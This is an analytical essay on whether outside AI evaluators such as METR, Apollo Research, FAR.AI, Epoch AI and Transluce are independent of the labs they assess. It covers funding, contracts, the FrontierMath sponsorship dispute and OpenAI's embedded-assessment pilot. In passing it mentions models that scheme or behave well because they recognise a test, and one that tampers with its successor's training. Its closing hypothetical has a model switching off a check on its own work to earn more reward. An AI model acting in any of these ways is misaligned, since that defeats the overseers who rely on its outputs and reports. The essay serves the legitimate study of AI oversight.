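METR had worked under harsher terms a few weeks earlier. Anthropic could redact METR's shorter review of another part of the August risk report, or veto its publication (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic did neither, and METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions. An unused veto can still influence a draft if the writers know about it. METR had agreed to the review before Anthropic announced new arrangements for evaluators in October, and METR expected different terms in future.

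METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre, Constellation, which hosts some lab staff. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes this disclosure and argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for accountants. He notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as conflicted. METR disclosed only social ties, but sharing a building with the people whose work you assess makes it harder to be blunt about them.

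Gyges makes a better point about authority. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. A bank cannot send its supervisor away, but Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, even though METR refuses its money.

### Foundations that own AI shares

An evaluator that receives no money from anyone from a lab can still be funded by a foundation that owns shares in the lab. When the lab does well, the foundation has more to give away, and the evaluators it supports may expect larger grants.

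Critics mostly point to Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, advises it on grants. The circulating figures for Good Ventures' Anthropic shares come from a hostile post by Kevin Bass (kevinnbass, 2026). He values the shares at $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later, and says they make up most of the foundation's portfolio. These figures are best treated as unconfirmed because they don't come from the foundation.

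Even if Bass is right about the amount, the effect on an evaluator could be small. Suppose a foundation owns $7.7 billion of Anthropic shares and gives away 5% of its assets each year, and one evaluator receives 2% of its grants. If the evaluator's report lowered Anthropic's value by 1%, the foundation would lose $77 million on paper. It would give away $3.85 million less each year, of which the evaluator would lose $77,000. If Anthropic collapsed, the evaluator would lose $7.7 million a year by the same calculation.

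On these assumptions, an evaluator has little financial reason to avoid ordinary criticism of Anthropic. It has a stronger reason to avoid a finding that could ruin the company, which is the kind the public would most need to hear. The calculation leaves out the possibility that a foundation stops funding an evaluator whose reports it dislikes. The evaluator could then lose its entire grant, but a foundation that funds evaluators because it fears what AI might do would undermine its own purpose by cutting them off for this reason.

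It is also unclear how much of this applies to METR. Bass writes that METR is on Anthropic's payroll, which contradicts METR's own account, and his argument rests on the indirect tie through foundations. METR does not name Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving among its funders, although its list is incomplete. But Open Philanthropy appears to have recommended about $1.5 million in 2022 for the Alignment Research Center, which METR split off from the following year. METR does name Schmidt Sciences, the charity of Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google and may well still own shares in it.

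Other groups have much clearer links to Coefficient Giving. Coefficient gave Epoch AI $22.7 million in October 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*, and it also funds Redwood Research.

Coefficient Giving requires staff who investigate grants to disclose their conflicts of interest. It can then tell the people who approve the grant, bring in an independent reviewer or take the employee off the case. These steps work well if a grant officer is married to someone at a lab, but they cannot do much about shares that belong to the foundation, because a replacement grant officer would be giving away the same money.

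A foundation could weaken its financial tie to AI companies by selling its shares in them and buying a broad mix of other investments. Selling is hard while a company is private and becomes easier once its shares trade publicly. Until it sells, the foundation could publish its holdings so that evaluators can mention them in their reports.

### Bak-Coleman's map and the replies to it

In November 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published an open letter calling on frontier companies to rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Transluce helped to found the forum, and METR has close ties to it. In response, Bak-Coleman mapped the connections between the forum's members, AI companies, wealthy investors and charities.

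In his account, billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that set up self-described independent evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Much of the money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to where it will do the most good and has long worried about dangerous AI. The evaluators are also linked through Rajiv Dattani, a board member of METR and its former chief operating officer, who was a founding adviser to Transluce.

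Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine the same arrangement in the oil industry, with a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" paying for the evaluators of BP and Shell. Few people would call those evaluators independent just because a non-profit stood between them and the oil companies. His concern is whether the public can be expected to trust the evaluators, which accountants call independence in appearance. He is not accusing particular evaluators of dishonesty.

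The oil comparison is persuasive about how these ties look, but a map of this kind cannot show how strong each one is. A grant that pays half of an organisation's salaries and a job that someone left five years ago both appear as a line. Bak-Coleman also cites research on company-sponsored drug trials, where the sponsor is usually testing its own product. A foundation that owns shares in Anthropic and supports METR is at least one step further removed from the product being tested. Such indirect funding could still cause bias, but the drug studies did not measure whether it does.

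The links could also bias an evaluator in either direction. Bass claims that the organisations around Anthropic profit from alarm about AI, and also that they cannot risk hurting Anthropic. A frightening report on Anthropic's models would serve the first interest but harm the second, so his theory could fit almost any finding METR published. To test it, someone would have to say beforehand which findings would contradict it.

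Defenders of the evaluators can point out that the gifts Transluce received from lab employees in 2025 came without conditions. That protects work already under way, but it does less to protect the next budget.

They can also point to the number of donors. METR names more than a dozen foundations, funds and individuals, so it could probably survive the loss of any one. But donors who own the same shares or belong to the same movement may stop giving for the same reason. If an evaluator has ten equal donors and six have most of their wealth in one AI company, a collapse in that company's value could threaten 60% of the evaluator's income. METR names its main supporters but not what each gave, so outsiders cannot tell how concentrated its funding is. Epoch AI, by contrast, publishes the amount and date of every donation of $70,000 or more.

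Both groups have published criticism of AI labs' work, which is the best reply to concerns about their donors' shares. METR (2026) criticised the reasoning in one of Anthropic's risk reports, and Transluce reported faults in an OpenAI model. Published criticism is better evidence of independence than any policy, because a group that publishes it runs some risk of losing access or donors. But these examples don't show whether the groups softened or dropped other findings.

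Bak-Coleman anticipates two further replies, that some billionaires have moved their shares into charitable foundations and that some former lab employees have sold theirs. He considers both irrelevant because he is criticising the structure, not anyone's intentions. But selling shares does matter. Barnes no longer gains when OpenAI's value rises, which is a good reason to trust her more. Moving shares into a foundation achieves less. The billionaire can no longer spend the money on himself, but the foundation's budget still depends on the company's success, and the evaluator's next grant may too.

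## Apollo Research, FAR.AI and Epoch AI: paid work for AI companies

Apollo Research, FAR.AI and Epoch AI charge AI companies for work, whereas METR refuses the labs' money and no AI company paid Transluce in 2025. The three that charge give similar reasons. When a non-profit tests a lab's model for free, the non-profit's donors cover part of a rich company's costs. FAR.AI and Epoch both set their prices to avoid this. Apollo argues that evaluators should earn a fair fee and that their field should model itself on larger, established industries.

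Underpaying evaluators can also make their work worse, as it probably did in Gujarat, where plants paid auditors less than a proper audit cost. But the right price is hard to find when only a few labs are buying and a few groups are selling. An evaluator would also hate to lose a fee large enough to pay for careful work.

### Apollo Research

Apollo Research started in May 2023 with eight researchers. It operated under the legal status of its fiscal sponsor, the research charity Rethink Priorities. Apollo had some initial funding and estimated that it needed another $1.4 million for its first year. Open Philanthropy later recommended a grant of $2,178,700 and listed interpretability among Apollo's main activities, along with evaluations and governance. Apollo now concentrates on scheming, its term for an AI system secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

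In January 2026 Apollo left its sponsor and became a public benefit corporation, the same legal form as Goodfire. Apollo Research (2026) explained that demand for its evaluations was growing faster than a non-profit could easily serve. The investment firm 50Y led its first funding round, and nine other investors joined. None of the ten is a frontier lab. Apollo did not announce how much it raised or whether any of the investors also own shares in a lab. Philanthropy still pays for part of its governance work and research. The new company bought the non-profit's intellectual property at a price based on an outside valuation, so its investors did not get the donor-funded work for free.

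Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who must be independent of the company and its funders and may put the company's mission ahead of other considerations. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. If the board grows to six, a second seat will go to a mission director, keeping their share of the votes at a third. That is enough to make the other directors listen to an objection, but not enough to stop them from accepting a bad contract under ordinary majority voting.

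#### Do the labs pay?

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) states that it generally requests fair market value from the organisations it works for. Apollo ran evaluations "for all major labs" in 2025, according to *About Apollo*. Neither page names any labs that paid.

Apollo refuses any payment that depends on the outcome of its work, as accountants are required to. Outside its evaluation contracts, it also refuses grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Transluce's policy has no such ban on grants from labs. Under Apollo's rule, Goodfire could not have accepted Anthropic's investment if it had expected to evaluate Anthropic's models.

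Apollo also excludes anyone with a financial interest in a lab from evaluating that lab. This rule works for an employee who owns OpenAI shares, but not for employees who own shares in Apollo itself. Startups usually give their staff shares, and if Apollo has done so since changing its legal form, its evaluators will gain financially if the labs remain good customers. Apollo cannot exclude all of them.

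The labs may also become customers for Apollo's software. Apollo sells Watcher, a tool that monitors AI coding agents for dangerous behaviour, and is first seeking customers among the companies furthest ahead in building or using such agents. A separate part of the company develops its products. This helps, but the same shareholders profit from both parts, and a harsh evaluation could lose Apollo a software sale.

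Apollo's research raises a similar problem. In 2025 Apollo worked with OpenAI on training methods meant to make models scheme less, and it is now checking from inside OpenAI whether the company's training encourages scheming. If OpenAI uses methods from that project, Apollo will partly be judging its own work. It would be sensible to give that part of the assessment to people who did not work on the project.

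#### What Apollo may publish

Apollo's ordinary contracts are not public, so outsiders do not know whether a lab can review a draft, delay it or forbid publication. Apollo promises to report its research truthfully and to turn down work that would misrepresent its results, but neither promise requires it to publish anything.

Apollo also has its own reasons for secrecy. Each new project starts at the highest level of confidentiality, and anyone who wants to share more has to justify it. This is a reasonable way to handle research that could help someone build a dangerous system, and it means that a missing report is not evidence that a lab suppressed one.

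In 2024 Apollo published evidence that frontier models can scheme, which is some reassurance of its independence because the finding was unflattering to the models' developers. But if Apollo has published nothing about a particular model, readers cannot tell whether it never tested the model or tested it and was not allowed to publish the results. It could settle this by listing the models it has tested, who paid, and whether the developer had any say over publication. Apollo has also not disclosed its total income from labs or the share that comes from its largest client, so outsiders cannot measure how much it depends on their fees.

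### FAR.AI's 10% cap

FAR.AI, a non-profit, caps its revenue from for-profit AI developers at 10% of its total revenue each year, according to its *We are committed to transparency*. Money from charities acting on a developer's behalf counts towards the cap. FAR.AI charges for-profit developers market rates where practical, and its leadership must approve every engagement.

If FAR.AI raises $9 million in a year from donors and governments, it can earn up to $1 million from AI developers, which would be 10% of its total income. If every developer cancelled its contract at once, FAR.AI would lose at most a tenth of its income and could probably carry on. Its cap is much stricter than the accountants' 15% limit because it covers all developers together. The accountants' limit applies to each client separately, so an audit firm could in theory earn 90% of its income from six clients in the same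 industry.

Like the accountants' limit, the cap protects the organisation better than it protects the people doing the work, who may lose their jobs when a contract ends. FAR.AI could reduce this risk by promising to keep its consultants on for a year after a client leaves.

The limit also rises and falls with donations. If FAR.AI's other income fell from $9 million to $4.5 million, the most it could earn from developers would fall to $500,000. It would have to give up half of a $1 million contract when it most needed the money, and its leaders might be tempted to relax the rule. A very large grant lets FAR.AI take on more lab work that year, even if the grant has to last for several years.

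Personal gifts from lab employees do not obviously count toward the cap, so a group that got a third of its income from Anthropic's staff, as Transluce did, could meet such a cap. The cap also does not limit how much a group relies on a lab for access to its models.

#### Confidential results

Even a small contract can prevent an auditor from publishing an important finding. FAR.AI retains the right to publish insights that do not reveal confidential information, and it has turned down contracts that restricted its rights. It may withhold a result to prevent clear harm, for example until a developer has fixed a weakness, but not to protect a company from competitors. However, it also signs non-disclosure agreements and may give the client ownership of the work. It acknowledges that it therefore often cannot comment publicly on these engagements, such as its tests of unreleased models.

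FAR.AI will not sign anything that would jeopardise its freedom to comment on models the public can use. If it found a jailbreak in March while testing an unreleased model, and the lab released the model in May without fixing the problem, FAR.AI could test the public version and report that the jailbreak works. But it might not be able to reveal that the lab had known since March, the fact a regulator would most want to know.

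This freedom is less useful to interpretability researchers. If an interpretability team signed a similar agreement and then found signs of deception in a closed model before release, it could not repeat the analysis afterwards without the lab's help. The team would need its first contract to include the right to publish.

FAR.AI has promised to disclose what fraction of its revenue comes from consulting for developers, and to acknowledge paid work in its papers. Its policy page links to its tax filings for 2022 to 2024 but does not state the fraction. Readers therefore know FAR.AI's cap on this income, but not whether the actual fraction is 1% or 9%.

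### Epoch AI and the FrontierMath contract

Epoch AI's dispute over FrontierMath is the clearest public case of a lab's contract keeping an evaluator quiet. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch keeps most of them unpublished because a model trained on them might recall an answer without being able to work it out.

Nat Friedman, a technology investor, paid for a pilot of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch then approached several possible funders and reached a deal with OpenAI. According to Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a planned set of 50. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

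More than 60 mathematicians contributed to FrontierMath, which Epoch announced in November 2024. Epoch had asked OpenAI for permission to name it as the sponsor but had not yet received permission. On 20 December, OpenAI unveiled its o3 model, which scored 25.2% on the benchmark. No earlier model had passed 2%. The same day, Epoch added a footnote to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The footnote did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems or had most of the answers.

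OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, Epoch's maths benchmark, became public in January 2025, after an Epoch contractor complained in an online post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many contributors had not known about it. The contributors had signed agreements to keep the problems secret and were not supposed to discuss them by email. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in a reply. He said that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing who was paying, that OpenAI could see much of the data, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder.

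The contract only partly explains why Epoch did not disclose more about the sponsorship. Epoch later acknowledged that it had always been free to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, as long as it did not name the company. It told only some of them. It had permission to name OpenAI from 20 December but did not explain the ownership and access arrangement until the following month.

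#### What OpenAI could do with the problems

OpenAI could have trained o3 on the problems, in which case the score would have meant very little. Besiroglu said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to. Other commenters wanted the agreement in writing. One contributing mathematician doubted that this would help, because outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had kept its word and people often train on data without noticing. Another commenter replied that a written promise would at least expose OpenAI to legal action if a whistleblower revealed a breach. A written promise is clearly better, even if it only deters deliberate cheating.

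A lab can also benefit without training on the problems, by running the benchmark on dozens of experimental models and keeping the changes that raise the score. Over time, its models may become better suited to that benchmark than to mathematics in general. Other labs could not do this with FrontierMath because Epoch could not give them the problems.

OpenAI probably did not do much of this with o3. Its researcher Nat McAleese said the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. The timing supports him, since Epoch hired its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, for the project only in September 2024, according to Scientific American, and OpenAI announced o3 that December. Glazer thought the score was legitimate but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test.

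The economist Paul Romer doubted that such a test would ever be independent. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, he objected that OpenAI would receive the wording of the 50 reserved problems and could pay other mathematicians to solve them. According to a commenter on the contractor's post, Epoch's job advertisements offered $300 to $1,000 for writing a problem, and OpenAI could easily have afforded several times that for each solution.

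Romer was right about the weakness in the design but too pessimistic about Epoch, which went on to publish an unfavorable result about OpenAI, the company that paid for the benchmark. In April 2025 Epoch published its own test of o3. The model scored about 10%, lower than OpenAI had originally stated, as Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3*. Epoch suggested innocent explanations for the gap, including that OpenAI had used more computing power in its test and a different selection of problems.

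Epoch later added a harder set, Tier 4, and withheld some of its problems from OpenAI, which answers Romer's objection for those problems. The table uses figures from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, which compares an OpenAI model's scores on problems for which OpenAI does and does not have the solutions.

| Part of FrontierMath | Problems | What OpenAI had | Solved by GPT-5.4 Pro |
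|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3, main set | 237 | Problems and solutions | 52% |
| Tiers 1–3, held-out set | 53 | Problems only | 42% |
| Tier 4, main set | 28 | Problems and solutions | 25% |
| Tier 4, held-out set | 20 | Neither | 55% |

The model did better on the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had never seen, the opposite of what cheating would produce. Epoch found neither gap statistically significant. The comparison could detect memorised answers, but it would easily miss a smaller advantage. With only 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, the 10-point gap is compatible with a range from a disadvantage of about 5 points to an advantage of about 25. The held-out problems may also differ in difficulty from the rest.

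#### The payment and the silence

Earlier disclosure would have prevented only one of the two kinds of damage. If Epoch had announced on the first day that OpenAI was paying for the benchmark, owned the problems and could see the answers, the mathematicians could have taken that into account when deciding whether to take part, and readers could have treated the 25.2% as a company's own score on a test whose answers it held. But OpenAI would still have had an advantage over its rivals, and Epoch would still have needed a held-out set.

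If OpenAI had paid in secret but received no problems or answers, its score would have been much more credible, but Epoch would still have hidden the sponsor's identity from the contributors. Some would probably have refused to take part if they had known. Levine, one of the contributing mathematicians, guessed from the start that the project had an industry sponsor, probably OpenAI. He drafted an email withdrawing because he thought the project compared poorly with his other research on the balance between safety and AI progress, but he never sent it and later thought that staying had been right. Contributors who had not guessed had no chance to make that choice.

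The payment therefore did little harm, but the ownership and access that OpenAI received for it weakened the benchmark. The access gave one lab a private copy of a test that the public used to compare labs. Concealing the arrangement also wronged the contributors and misled the public. One commenter on the contractor's post accepted the payment and OpenAI's access to the solutions and objected only to the concealment, but that view is too lenient about the access.

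The silence also made honest results harder to believe. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies' claims, called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" (Meyer, 2025, *'Manipulative and disgraceful'*). He wanted OpenAI to reveal the terms of the deal and whether it had trained on the problems, directly or indirectly. If the terms had been public in November, the argument in January would have been only about the score.

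A cap like FAR.AI's might not have prevented any of this. Epoch did not say what OpenAI paid, but a commenter estimated that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million. Under a 10% cap, an organisation with an annual income of $4 million could have accepted $400,000 and still signed the same secrecy clause. To accept $2 million, it would have needed an annual income of $20 million.

The same lesson applies to tests for deception. If a lab owned an auditor's test questions, it could adjust its models until they passed, and the auditor's report would look as reassuring as before. An auditor should own its tests, or at least withhold a substantial part of them from every lab.

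### What Epoch changed

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly. It has mostly kept this promise. When it reports FrontierMath scores, it now states which problems and solutions OpenAI has, even when the model did well.

Epoch also set up a newer benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, differently. The pilot consisted of 14 research questions that mathematicians had tried and failed to answer, so there was no answer key to leak. Programs called verifiers check whether proposed solutions work. Schmidt Sciences supported the pilot with a grant. Epoch alone owns the benchmark, and in *FrontierMath* it commits to selling everyone access to the verifiers on the same terms. According to Epoch's *About FrontierMath*, OpenAI was the only buyer when the full version came out in July 2026.

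This is a much better arrangement. Any lab can buy what OpenAI bought, and a solution to an open problem is valuable no matter who paid to have it checked. Buyers must report any success to Epoch and to the mathematician who contributed the problem. The published condition does not mention failures, so a lab could try thousands of times in private and announce only the attempt that worked.

OpenAI still owns most of the original benchmark. In June 2026 Epoch corrected or removed problems after finding errors in 42% of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. There is no sign that the funding caused the errors. But because OpenAI had exclusive access, researchers at other labs, who had good reason to look for mistakes, could not examine most of the problems. Epoch also lists a "FrontierMath Data Audit" among its paid work for OpenAI in 2026, so OpenAI has been paying for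 checks on a benchmark that ranks its own models.

#### Epoch's list of funders

Epoch AI publishes more about its income than Apollo or FAR.AI does on its policy pages. It lists its larger donations and names its paying clients, though it may leave out jobs worth less than $30,000. Besides OpenAI, its clients include Google DeepMind and xAI, which paid for model evaluations in 2025, and Anthropic, which paid for a small benchmark pilot in 2024. When choosing partners, Epoch asks several questions, including whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes, but it does not list this as a condition that every contract must meet.

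Epoch's donations suggest that it depends far more on one foundation than on any lab. Coefficient Giving has given it about $47.8 million since June 2022, roughly 96% of all donations with a stated amount. The rest add up to about $2.2 million. Epoch could do without OpenAI as a client, but it would struggle to replace Coefficient. Any AI shares behind Coefficient's money probably matter more to Epoch's budget than the labs' fees do.

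Epoch also invests part of its reserves in AI and semiconductor stocks, within a diversified portfolio. It reasons that if AI advances quickly, the shares will rise and it will have more money when its work matters most. Transluce does not allow itself to make such investments. The conflict of interest is probably small for a diversified investor, but Epoch's findings can affect how investors see these companies, and Epoch would lose little by holding other assets.

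The list gives no amounts for paid work, which is a large gap. It shows that OpenAI hired Epoch in 2024 and again in 2026, but readers cannot work out what share of Epoch's income came from OpenAI in either year.

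## OpenAI's embedded assessments: the terms of access

Transluce is charging OpenAI nothing for its work inside the company, so a cap on fees would not affect that work. But OpenAI decides which models Transluce's staff can use, approves the people Transluce sends, and can ask Transluce to remove material from its report. Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire have agreed to similar embedded assessments, each with its own task.

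### From the September pledges to the November pilot

In September 2026 leaders of frontier labs called for a slower pace of development and proposed embedded evaluators as the first step, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Anthropic pledged to give outside evaluators the same level of access as its employees. On 12 September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give them "employee-like access". By then, details of the Hugging Face breach had shaken the field, NPR reported.

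Nobody defined "employee-like" access. An employee can read internal discussions, ask colleagues awkward questions and follow up on hints without asking permission each time. OpenAI's later terms restrict assessors most in these respects.

Apollo set out the case for such access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders had mostly tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. By then the lab may have been using the model internally for months, and a misaligned model could already have done harm, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Testing the finished model also cannot check the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and many risks depend on these. Finally, models may behave well because they recognise a test. Apollo argued that testing the final version could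 not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it wanted to become an embedded evaluator, but the argument is sound.

On 22 September OpenAI published its own principles for outside assessors, written by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with external safety experts. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI wants assessors to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company is managing the risks of some activity adequately. A safety case consists of safety claims, which are specific assertions about a model that evidence can test. Each claim should state its limits and the conditions it covers. Assessors would check whether the evidence supports the claims, whether OpenAI's teams kept to the conditions, whether the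 company's training methods reward deception, and whether jailbreaks can get past its safeguards.

These are good questions, and an assessor who has to confirm or reject a stated claim cannot easily be vague. However, the developer writes the claims, and could make one so narrow that it is true but tells the public very little, for instance by limiting it to one stage of one model's training. The principles also give labs time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it, and let them request redactions.

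### The dismissed researchers

On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

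OpenAI has not disclosed its specific reasons for the dismissals. It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, and it denied firing the researchers for raising safety concerns. OpenAI did not publicly link the dismissals to METR, but Korbak said the company had told him, verbally but not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her access to it for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it.

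Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that the three sent a joint letter on 8 October to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, among others. In it, they denied any foul play in their dealings with METR and denied leaking concerns to The Information about how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Any company could reasonably object if an employee gave a visitor secrets he had no authority to share. But the dismissals could weaken later assessments even if OpenAI was justified. An engineer who knows that METR's contact lost his job, but not which message led to his dismissal, will probably tell the next assessor less. OpenAI could reduce this fear by publishing what its staff may say to assessors and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits.

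The letter warned that OpenAI might use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. Less than six weeks later, OpenAI announced a new agreement with METR, so it had not ended that work, but the warning about access is harder to dismiss.

OpenAI announced its pilot on 16 November. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and has a preliminary agreement for another test of the company's monitoring. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, and will lose some of that time to the holidays. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling its commitments under a White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He welcomed the pilot, which was voluntary, but said it did not give assessors the access Altman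 had promised.

### Scope, staff and costs

Transluce and Apollo have published enough of their terms to show which decisions OpenAI keeps and what they can tell the public if OpenAI refuses a request.

| Matter | What OpenAI decides | What the assessor can disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Further access for Transluce | Whether to grant each request | What it requested, what OpenAI refused, and the effect on its conclusions |
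| Transluce's embedded staff | Whether to approve each person | The conditions of the work, with no specific promise about rejected staff |
| What employees tell Apollo | Whether to confirm it formally | That OpenAI declined, and how this limits the conclusions |
| Redactions for both groups | What confidential material to ask them to remove | Whether the removals affected the conclusions |
| Transluce's results on internal-only models | Nothing case by case, since the agreement bans publication | No results |

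Transluce will review the tests OpenAI uses after the main stage of training to detect problems such as deception and manipulation. It can see "select" evaluations and can ask for more during the review. Its promise to publish a record of requests and refusals is one of the best terms in the agreement. If OpenAI refused to share the results of a deception test, readers would at least know that the test existed and that Transluce had wanted to see it. But the record won't cover documents Transluce doesn't know about.

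METR has a narrower scope but more freedom within it. OpenAI selected the training run, and METR can set its own priorities and change its searches as it learns more. This is a sensible compromise if the run is representative. OpenAI says the run is the largest, which makes it a natural choice, but a smaller run could contain a worse problem.

OpenAI must approve each person Transluce embeds, and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A lab needs to know who is in its offices, but these grounds leave OpenAI considerable room to object to a critic. If Transluce hired one of the three dismissed researchers, for example, OpenAI could cite confidentiality and reject that person. Transluce could fill the gap in the table by reporting how many people OpenAI rejected and on which of the three grounds, without naming anyone.

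Neither Transluce nor its staff will accept payment for the pilot. OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies the devices and desks. Apollo normally asks labs to pay fair market value, so readers of its reports will want to know what OpenAI paid.

OpenAI's protocols also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. For an embedded team, a cooling-off period would need to cover moves to OpenAI's rivals as well as to OpenAI, since an assessor who leaves for Anthropic could take OpenAI's secrets. A cooling-off period after the assessment addresses the move but not job talks during the assessment, which were the problem when METR assessed Anthropic. A better rule would require an assessor who begins such talks to leave the team at once. Transluce's account of the pilot does not mention a cooling-off period.

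### Models, transcripts and employees

Transluce will use a handful of OpenAI's models, including at least one unreleased model. It can read their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. Apollo's access list for the first stage of its work, which Mowshowitz quotes from OpenAI, is longer and includes selected training checkpoints, relevant training data, records of how OpenAI intervened in training, and behaviour that the company's monitors flagged.

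Some of this access is not new. In November 2025, OpenAI said it had already given outside testers early checkpoints, versions of models with fewer safeguards and, in several cases, direct access to chains of thought. The main gain is access to training records, because a checkpoint alone doesn't show how a model came to behave as it does. If a model learned to deceive because training rewarded it, Apollo could search the records for the rewards that caused this and for any attempt by OpenAI to correct them.

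Neither list includes activations, although Transluce specialises in evaluations that use a model's internals. Transluce may run some of its own tools on the models, but it is unclear from the announcement whether these include tools that read activations. Only Goodfire's assignment refers explicitly to model internals, and Goodfire's findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers. The pilot may therefore produce much better evidence about how OpenAI trains and tests its models, but no independent interpretability audit of any of them.

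Contact with employees is more restricted than access to records. Apollo may talk to people OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches an assessor, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with them. An employee who wants to report something their manager has ignored would therefore have to let the company know they are talking to Apollo, and after the October dismissals, many would keep quiet instead.

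Apollo also cannot publish information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. The rule is defensible because an engineer may misremember or know only part of what happened, and a formal company statement is better evidence than a casual remark. But the rule also lets OpenAI choose which remarks become evidence. If an engineer says that a monitor was switched off for a week and the logs no longer exist, Apollo may be unable to report it unless OpenAI attests to it.

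Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions. That discourages OpenAI from refusing, because readers will suspect that the statement was true. But they may be wrong, since OpenAI should also decline to attest to a false statement. It would help if OpenAI had to say whether it declined because the statement was inaccurate, confidential, or impossible to verify.

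### What the assessors may publish

Transluce and Apollo both control the wording of their reports, but OpenAI sees Transluce's before publication and may ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Almost everything an embedded assessor learns is non-public, so these rights could cover most of a report.

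Transluce can take a disagreement over access or redactions first to its contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go directly to the committee, which will receive the full, unredacted findings. A manager who removed an embarrassing passage without good reason would know that the committee could compare the two versions. This is a useful check, but the committee is still part of OpenAI's governance. Enron's auditors also had access to a board committee, but its members rarely spoke to them outside formal meetings.

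The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is stricter than the redaction rule, because Transluce cannot publish even its conclusions. It can study an unreleased model for six weeks, find that the model deceives its users, and tell the committee, but the public report will cover only released models. Transluce has not said whether the ban on a result ends when OpenAI releases the model. This is the largest gap in its terms, because labs use their newest models internally before anyone else has them, and Apollo's case for embedded evaluators rested partly on the dangers of that period.

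OpenAI's protocols also provide for "responsible disclosure periods", which are common in computer security. A researcher who finds a security flaw tells the software's developer and waits for a fix before publishing, so that criminals do not learn of the flaw first. The same delay is justified for a new jailbreak. It makes less sense for a finding that training rewarded deception, because an attacker can do little with that knowledge and the fix might require another training run. If publication waited for the fix, people could use the model for months before learning of the problem.

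#### An unfavourable finding with its evidence removed

Suppose Apollo examines 2,000 records from one stage of training. In 60 of them (3%), a model switched off a check on its own work and earned a higher reward as a result. Apollo concludes that OpenAI's first claim, that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, is false for this stage. An approved engineer also mentions that the team noticed the problem in August.

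OpenAI asks Apollo to remove the transcripts, the description of the training tasks and the figure of 60, saying a competitor could learn from them how OpenAI trains its models. OpenAI declines to confirm what the engineer said, and Apollo finds no document that does.

Under the announced terms, Apollo could still report that it had rejected the claim. It could describe its methods, explain that OpenAI had removed the main evidence and declined an attestation, and warn that readers could not check the result. A regulator reading the report would know that a specific safety claim had failed, which is far more than the public could learn from a chatbot, and would know what to ask OpenAI next.

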